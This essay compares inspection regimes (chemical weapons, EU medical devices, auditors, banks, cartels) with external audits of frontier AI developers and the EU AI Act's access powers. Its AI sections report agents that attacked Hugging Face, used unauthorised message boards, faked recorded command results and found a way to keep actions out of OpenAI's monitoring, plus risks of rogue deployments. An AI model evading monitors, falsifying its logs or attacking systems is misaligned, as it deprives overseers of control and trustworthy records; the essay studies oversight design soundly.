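Deterrence may still have kept some governments compliant, but it cannot explain why those that accused Iran and Syria did not request challenge inspections. The United States has also weakened the inspection power by adding an exception that the treaty does not contain. Its law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security.

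### The certifier who always called ahead

Regulators can inspect companies much more often than states request challenge inspections of each other, but they too can fail to use their right to make unannounced visits. The best-known example involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants.

European law required makers of higher-risk medical devices to hire a "notified body", a usually private organisation that a member state has approved to check products and factories. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes how the managers kept these purchases out of the company's books and forged invoices so that PIP seemed to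 be buying the expected amount of medical gel.

TÜV assessed the breast implant manufacturer PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP passed every time. TÜV never physically examined an implant or audited PIP's business records. The French authorities received information about possible problems in 2009 and uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

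Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. Her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a certifier, or "notified body", had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that a certifier's role is to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national law.

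Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV knew, or should have known, about the fraud before she received her implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen question how TÜV could have known. Announced visits were very unlikely to reveal such a fraud, and TÜV had no duty to make unannounced ones, so it could hardly have learned of the fraud except from public information. An auditor would mostly need the wider access to find the evidence required to trigger it.

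TÜV may have had one public warning, in 2000, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found problems with PIP's silicone. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, partly because it thought the certifier should have reacted to those findings. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015 and considered the findings irrelevant. France's highest court set that judgment aside in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. French and German judges reached different conclusions about the same auditor and fraud.

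### Unannounced audits of device makers

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made most of what Schmitt had asked for mandatory. A notified body must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and sample the products. It keeps the schedule secret from the manufacturer and can visit suppliers too. It must also check that the amount of raw material matches the number of finished devices.

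The last of these checks resembles nuclear material accountancy and compute accounting, and it has the same weakness. PIP had forged its invoices to make the quantities of medical gel look right, so an auditor comparing the invoices with the number of implants might have found no discrepancy. To catch the fraud, the auditor would have had to ask the gel's supplier what it had really sold.

Sampling would have been more direct. If a quarter of the implants in the factory contained the wrong gel, an inspector who tested ten at random would have about a 94% chance of picking at least one of them. That chance depends on the visit being unannounced, because managers with notice could move the bad implants elsewhere and reduce it to zero.

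The EU may now reduce these visits. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have notified bodies make unannounced audits only when they had a specific reason ("for-cause"). They could replace in-person visits with remote audits, and routine surveillance could fall to once every two years for manufacturers without safety problems. The Commission argues that the present rules are often out of proportion to the risk and lead manufacturers to withdraw useful devices. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission would also gain the power to set rules on how notified bodies carry out unannounced audits and test samples.

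MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, supports the change. It expects certifiers to focus their scrutiny, including unannounced audits, according to risk, a company's record and reports about devices already in use. Team-NB, the certifiers' association, objects that the proposal as a whole would reduce oversight below its level under the old directives (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision*). Both groups have money at stake. Team-NB's director also warned that some smaller certifiers could go bankrupt, although she put the cost of certifiers' work at less than 0.3% of the European device market.

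On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, in favour of simplifying the rules. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the member states.

Under a "for-cause" rule, an auditor would depend on whistleblowers, injured patients or foreign regulators for a reason to make a surprise visit, which was the difficulty in the Schmitt case. Occasional random visits avoid this dependence and do not signal to the company that anyone suspects it.

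### Auditors, banks and cartels

Financial auditing has a second layer, in which a public body inspects the private auditors. Companies on US stock exchanges choose and pay their own auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to check the auditors' work. Every year, the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects the rest at least every three years and can order a special inspection at any time.

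The Board's inspectors choose which of a firm's audits to review, some because they look risky and some at random, and the firm has no say. The firm also cannot hide an audit, because every listed company has to publish its auditor's report. These reports give the Board a nearly complete list of audits that does not depend on the firm, but nobody publishes an equivalent list of AI training runs.

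The firm learns which audits the Board has chosen before inspectors arrive, and even a little more warning can be valuable. The accounting firm KPMG obtained stolen information about which of its audits the Board would inspect, and its staff altered past work on them. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating in internal training exams.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, has long stationed examiners inside the largest ones instead of relying on surprise inspections. By law, these examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Their ordinary access has so few limits that they hardly need a separate right to wider access.

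Even so, embedded examiners can miss things. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase when traders in one office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, in what became known as the "London Whale" affair. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left data on this portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC and had not told the agency when the portfolio grew tenfold in 2011. The subcommittee also criticised the OCC for failing to follow up warning signs. The examiners had the legal right to see everything, but they relied on the bank to tell them where to look. Embedded evaluators at an AI developer could easily come to rely on the developer in the same way.

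Competition authorities have no declaration to check, because companies in a cartel secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. The European Commission can therefore arrive at a company's offices without warning, copy documents, seal rooms and question staff. It often acts on information from a cartel member that has confessed in return for a reduced fine or no fine.

The Commission needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to order such a search, and it must state in advance what it is investigating. In 2015 the EU's highest court annulled search orders against the German rail company Deutsche Bahn because of how the Commission had conducted an earlier search. Before that search, officials had briefed their inspectors about a separate complaint that the original order did not cover. The inspectors found documents about that complaint, and the Commission relied on them to order the further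 searches. Inspectors may follow up on evidence they find by accident, but they may not use a search for one suspected violation as a pretext to investigate another.

The European Commission can fine a company that obstructs a search up to 1% of its annual turnover. The energy company E.ON paid €38 million because someone had broken a seal that inspectors left on a door overnight. The Commission did not have to show that the room contained anything incriminating.

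| | Chemical challenge inspection | EU device audits | US audit oversight | US resident bank examiners | EU competition searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Member states, using reports from companies | The manufacturer | Audit firms, with listed companies publishing their auditors' reports | The bank | Nobody, though cartel members may confess |
| Who inspects | OPCW staff | A notified body that the manufacturer pays | The PCAOB | The OCC | European Commission officials |
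| What opens the wider layer | A request by another state | The calendar, at least once every five years, or evidence of a problem | The Board's own choice of audits, or a special inspection | Nothing further, since routine access is almost unlimited | Reasonable suspicion of a specific offence |
| Notice | At least 12 hours, then up to 108 hours before entry | None | Usually some weeks | None needed, since examiners are already there | None |
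| Consequence of refusal | A breach of the treaty, which members can take to the UN | Loss of the certificate, and so of the EU market | Penalties, up to loss of the right to audit listed companies | Fines, orders and possible prosecution | Fines, with help from national police to gain entry |
| Protection of secrets | Managed access and confidential reports | A duty of professional secrecy | Confidential files; some criticisms stay private if the firm fixes them within a year | Confidential reports; showing examiners legal advice does not waive privilege | Inspectors may not read advice from outside lawyers |
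| Record of use | No known request since 1997 | A legal duty since 2021, which the EU may now narrow | Every year at the largest firms | Continuous | Regular |

The chemical challenge inspection is the only one of these powers that depends on one party accusing an equal, and the only one that has never been used. The competition search also begins with suspicion, but the official who orders it does not risk being searched in return.

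### When the inspected company pays

TÜV worked for PIP under a contract. A certifier in this position has commercial reasons not to be the strictest in the market, because a dissatisfied manufacturer can switch to another. The certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but unlike a public authority, it can't force entry or seize a second set of accounts.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and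 had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report emissions as within the limit when they were actually above it, and the factories in the group then reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But auditors in both groups had access to the same kinds of chimneys, so the results are strong evidence that the terms on which auditors work can matter as much as what they are allowed to see.

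Who controls the money probably matters more than where it comes from. The OCC also relies on fees from the banks it examines, but the fees are compulsory and a bank can't replace an examiner it finds too strict, although it can, with some trouble, move to a different regulator. An AI developer that selects its auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to renew the contract is in a position much closer to PIP's than to a bank's.

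### Do surprise visits find more?

The evidence on whether unannounced inspections find more problems is mixed. In 2014 the FDA, which had often given Indian drug factories weeks of notice, began a trial of inspecting them with little or none. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in 2019 that the share of inspections ending in the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60%. The figure compares two periods, and inspectors may also have become stricter or picked worse factories.

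Ehlers and colleagues, in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to inspections with or without warning and scored them on 113 quality indicators. Unannounced inspections were no better at detecting problems than announced ones.

The two results are compatible if surprise helps mainly against deliberate concealment of things that are easy to move or destroy. A drug factory can shred test records in an afternoon, and PIP could have moved its industrial gel. A hospital would struggle to change its everyday habits before a visit, and most hospitals are not trying to deceive anyone. If this explanation is right, surprise would also help against an AI developer trying to hide files or computing jobs.

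Unannounced visits also need not be random, and random visits can waste inspectors' time. In a second experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate at which the state regulator inspected a group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance barely improved, because the extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. This supports the European Commission's preference for targeted audits of device makers. But the Gujarat regulator already had some idea which factories were the worst, whereas PIP passed all eight of its assessments.

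## Access by agreement: assurance levels and embedded evaluators

Most outsiders who see inside a frontier AI developer are there because the developer agreed to let them in. TÜV had access to PIP on the same basis. Access by contract therefore has a poor record in at least one other industry, but there is still a serious case for it.

### The case for a contract

A contract can give auditors access quickly. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July 2026. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation, and the investigators started work at its offices that evening, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published their report on 26 August, six weeks after the attack ended. No legislature could pass a law, set up a regulator and hire inspectors in that time.

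People who can do this work are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because the alternative is relying entirely on governments to have the skills and keep up with the industry. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessors bring independent methods and specialist knowledge and may notice problems a company's own staff have missed. It wants them to supplement internal safety teams, not replace them. OpenAI has similarly described outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation".

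A developer that cooperates voluntarily can help auditors understand the material they are given. During the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI also raised their limit for running its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute so they could get through the data. An inspector with a legal right of entry could demand the same files but might get much less help with them.

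Evaluators given access by agreement have also found faults. For three weeks in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, each had a researcher inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed the faults that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. In March, METR had reported several new vulnerabilities from a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic.

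Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential material with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. If a developer can share it with them under controlled terms, it can probably do the same with a safety auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits by agreement vary widely in what they can establish. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusions. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

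| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Rough cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of how the company allocates compute; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; compute accounting; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Full access for several independently selected teams; tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections of sites |
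| Methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to defeat safeguards | Repeating some of the company's own tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Continuous automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Regular unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted compute; destructive tests on sample hardware |
| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs, if compute accounting is good enough | Even fairly small hidden training runs and inference jobs; systems without safeguards |
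| Cannot detect | Undisclosed systems or runs; any deliberate concealment | Undisclosed runs or "shadow" systems; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Collusion among several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware supply chains | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year with some investment, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments began soon. The table's entries for what AAL-3 and AAL-4 can detect are therefore design aims that no audit had yet tested.

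An AAL-2 auditor sees some compute records but assumes that the areas sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Access widens at AAL-3, where everything the company does is presumed to be in scope. The auditor needs no trigger to look at something new, and can use compute accounting to help decide where to look. AAL-4 adds surprise and physical inspections. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, and expect it to need government involvement.

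For now, however, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Even if the whole industry followed this advice, auditors still could not detect an undisclosed training run.

The scale also ties breadth of access to depth. An auditor would gain authority to look for unlisted models only after the developer had opened the internals of all its models. IAEA inspectors can visit an undeclared building without learning how everything in the declared ones works, and an AI auditor could in principle have a similar right. An auditor who can only query models from outside could still compare chip deliveries and electricity bills with the list of training runs, and ask about any discrepancy. Brundage and colleagues leave this to the higher levels because compute accounting is technically difficult, and they expect auditors at the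 lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. The difficulty is a good reason not to promise completeness at AAL-2, but a partial check there would still be better than none.

### Portfolio blindness

An accurate audit of one system can still lead to portfolio blindness, the mistake of reading a finding about that system as a finding about the whole company. For example, a developer's flagship chatbot can be well controlled while an internal tool built on the same model has much broader permissions.

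This can happen without anyone intending it. Auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see. A public product comes with documentation and a team whose job is to explain it, but an internal research model may have neither.

Suppose a developer has 40 model variants and one lacks the usual safeguards. An auditor who tests four at random has a 10% chance of including it (4/40). If the developer picks the four, the chance may be zero. Random selection would help, but only with variants on the list the auditor samples from.

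A system can also change after its audit. A developer can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They propose that auditors at AAL-2 develop a statistical signature of the audited model and check that the deployed model matches it. This should catch a developer that submits one model for audit and deploys another, but only if the auditor knows about the deployment.

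Auditing the company as a whole, as they recommend, gives the auditor more chances to learn of a system missing from the list of products. For instance, a record of who approved the use of a research model could lead the auditor to one.

### Three levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) defines a second scale with confusingly similar labels. The scale's Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, depend on how far an evaluator can see into a model, how much the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

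AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update to an existing model. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for a model significantly more capable than its predecessor. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the results. Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to wording in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

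In practice, time matters as much as depth of access. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluator with a month can tailor tests to the model, find bugs in them and run them again, which reduces both missed dangers and false alarms.

The two scales rank depth of access in roughly the same way, since AAL-1 to AAL-3 also move from black-box to white-box access. But Charnock and colleagues grade an evaluation of one model that the developer has handed over, so even AL3 has no bearing on completeness.

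### Testing a model, reviewing a company

Arrangements in 2026 ranged from tests of a single product to reviews of several companies at once. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final version and to one without the usual safeguards. It could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI updated its answers to some questions about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI controlled what METR saw, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public post.

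METR had secured better terms a few months earlier for a review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust.

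This review partly addressed portfolio blindness, because it covered internal models and was not tied to a product release. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they decided which of their non-public facts it could include. They could also withdraw at any point before approving those facts, without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether another company started and withdrew.

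METR acknowledged that needing the companies' goodwill affected its work. It offered the silent exit for that reason, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. The companies also chose what to provide. METR lists models and information, but access to these did not give it a right to check whether a company had withheld a more capable model.

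METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, including two sections of the August 2026 edition. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier review of this kind among the first AAL-1 audits. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but it starts from the company's account of itself.

The July test of OpenAI's monitoring gave two outside researchers unusually close access. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, working under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. In exchange, they accepted limits on what they could make public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose any redactions.

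### The Hugging Face investigation

While that test was under way, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher began investigating the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse the data.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, what instructions they had received, how the agents reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

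OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, and a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The investigators could not examine the company's safeguards, its planned remedies, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. California's attorney general later alleged in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

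Within these limits, the investigators managed to widen their access. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set, chosen with a simple text search for agents that had used the main message board. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

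Having two kinds of record helped the evaluators judge what was missing, because they could trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. They also worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the 18.8 million entries in the same store that they had not received as messages, and found no sign of deliberate communication. They concluded that they had records of the vast majority of the relevant activity.

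This was a real check for completeness, but it depended on OpenAI's consent at each step. The investigators could ask for more data but could not fetch it themselves from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it did not let them query the main model because it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers could not use it either. The records also had a weakness that OpenAI did not choose. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents had faked some of the recorded results of their own commands.

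OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private report had more than 100. The investigators could attach a statement about whether the redactions had removed anything important. They reported that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where the text noted it. METR admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from bringing in outside investigators affected its judgement during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

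The day before the agreement, METR had published its view that a thorough investigation should examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reported that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and METR accepted that a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of this narrower kind, and it gives little support to the idea that an investigation of its size could replace the full one.

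### The White House accord and the November agreements

OpenAI has linked its November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to the voluntary White House accord, in which it promised independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI and each assessor agreed on the scope of that assessor's work.

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The team will see selected models, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees the team can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI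 can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

Apollo plans two public reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. The rule for conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions a model that is not on Apollo's list and OpenAI declines to confirm that it exists, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its findings. To report the model itself, Apollo would need independent proof, which may be in systems it can't access.

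METR has more freedom, but within a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, sampling versions of the model from different stages and searching for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

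Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developer intends. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

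As far as their public terms show, none of the four agreements lets assessors extend their access to models or runs that OpenAI did not select. The agreements provide deeper baseline access than most evaluators have had, but no wider layer of access beyond it.

### What employee-level access would add

After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators with the same level of access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same. Mowshowitz argues that the November terms fall well short of that pledge because the projects are brief, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

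Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed safety researchers, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having such conversations when Altman had already committed publicly, and nobody had a good answer. Apollo, which accepted the terms, also believes truly independent oversight needs employee-level access. It regards the project as an ambitious first step, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*.

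OpenAI's public description is more modest than Altman's pledge. The company offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, unreleased versions of models and discussions with staff. It says the limits balance deep access, security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessment. It also says that the industry has no standard terms for embedded assessors, and calls these agreements a first phase. Reuters has reported that AI companies more generally worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals.

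That worry is reasonable, since the same few groups work for several competing developers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risk with precautions common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts and on-site reading rooms. OpenAI used escorts and its own devices in July, and that experience may be a better guide to what is practical than a general argument about secrecy. However, these precautions are better at protecting files than at stopping visitors from passing on what they remember.

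The critics are right that the published terms do not match the pledge. It should become clearer whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is working towards it once the first agreements end and the company decides whether to widen the next ones.

Employee-level access would help with completeness mainly by chance. Someone who can read internal messages, search the code and have lunch with engineers may hear of a project that was left off the list, whether by oversight or on purpose. This access would help much less if the company had hidden the project from most of its staff. Evaluators could also come to depend on the company's reports, as the bank examiners at JPMorgan Chase did.

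A contract could address this by obliging the developer to list every training run above a certain size, giving the auditor outside records to check the list against, and letting the auditor publish any refusal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason, as financial auditors do. They also want the industry to move away from auditors who depend financially on the companies they audit. But auditors depend on developers for more than money. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation and still had to consider whether developers would invite it back.

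A developer with something to hide has little reason to sign such a contract. Large customers and insurers could create a reason by refusing to deal with companies that have not had a serious audit, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to use their purchasing in the same way. Even then, the developer could let the contract lapse when it no longer needed those customers or insurers.

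## Access rights set in law

A statutory duty to admit auditors, unlike a contractual one, continues after a developer stops needing the customers who demanded an audit. Supporters of statutory access therefore argue that only law can secure access that a developer does not offer.

### What a legal right adds and what it costs

In May 2026 the European Union had passed its AI Act, but its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. Whether European officials could examine a model depended on which company had made it. OpenAI offered the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

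Opponents of legal access rights can cite the same episode. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, although it has no AI law to enforce. Its technical reputation may have helped it get access more than a legal right of entry would have.

Weak technical capacity is probably the most serious objection to government inspection. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, competes for staff with companies that pay far more. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they praised the British institute for paying unusually high government salaries and sending recruiters to California. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties, but warned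 that hundreds of models could soon cross the Act's compute threshold.

The largest developers can easily afford an audit, but cost could matter more if the law required auditors to hold a licence and few of them did. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a shortage of approved inspectors could have the same effect as a ban.

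The remaining worry is that an agency that can demand a company's model weights and keep its products off the market might use that power to control the company for political reasons unrelated to safety. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Judicial review and published grounds for each inspection would reduce this risk without removing it.

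These objections concern who should hold the power and how it should be limited, but they do not show that a contract could secure the same access from an unwilling developer.

### The EU AI Act as a layered design

The EU AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

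A short calculation gives a sense of the threshold. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 of them need

10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Frontier developers have far more chips than that.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation or any further information it needs to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send such a request. False or incomplete answers can lead to a fine, but the Commission must first discover what is false or missing.

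The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The phrase "in particular" allows for other evidence, such as an incident or a whistleblower's report. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives, but it doesn't need a court order or proof of a violation.

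The AI Office can evaluate models with its own staff, or the European Commission can appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* defines what they may demand, which can include model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't study the tests.

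These powers go well beyond the terms OpenAI gave its outside assessors in November. A company can object that the experts lack independence or competence, but the Commission decides. When judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule guards against the conflict of interest that TÜV had with PIP, but it could count against groups such as METR and Apollo, which have some of the most relevant experience because developers have given them access.

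Article 92 mainly deepens access. It covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so the Commission must already know which model it wants to examine. Evaluators with access to the hosting infrastructure might notice other work on the same machines, but only by chance. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets officials enter an office or data centre, which they can do in a competition search.

If a company fails to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, Article 52 of the Act allows the Commission to apply the stricter duties anyway once it becomes aware of the model. The scientific panel can also alert the Commission to such a model. Neither provision includes a power to search.

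The Commission could come closest to checking completeness by using Article 91 to request a list of all the models or training runs that the company had a duty to report. It could then compare the list with outside records and fine the company for an omission. It is less clear whether the Commission could ask for every large run, because the request must relate to duties under the Act.

Those duties have a gap where auditors most need information. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, also suggest that a model used only for internal processes can fall outside the rules if it is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer might therefore train a powerful model, use it for its own research, and have no duty to report it under the Act.

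### The powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

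The Commission used Article 91 within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

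The second set shows that a regulator can find companies that have not come forward when their products are public. The Commission could list the models on sale without asking the companies that made them. This method does not work for a model that its developer never releases.

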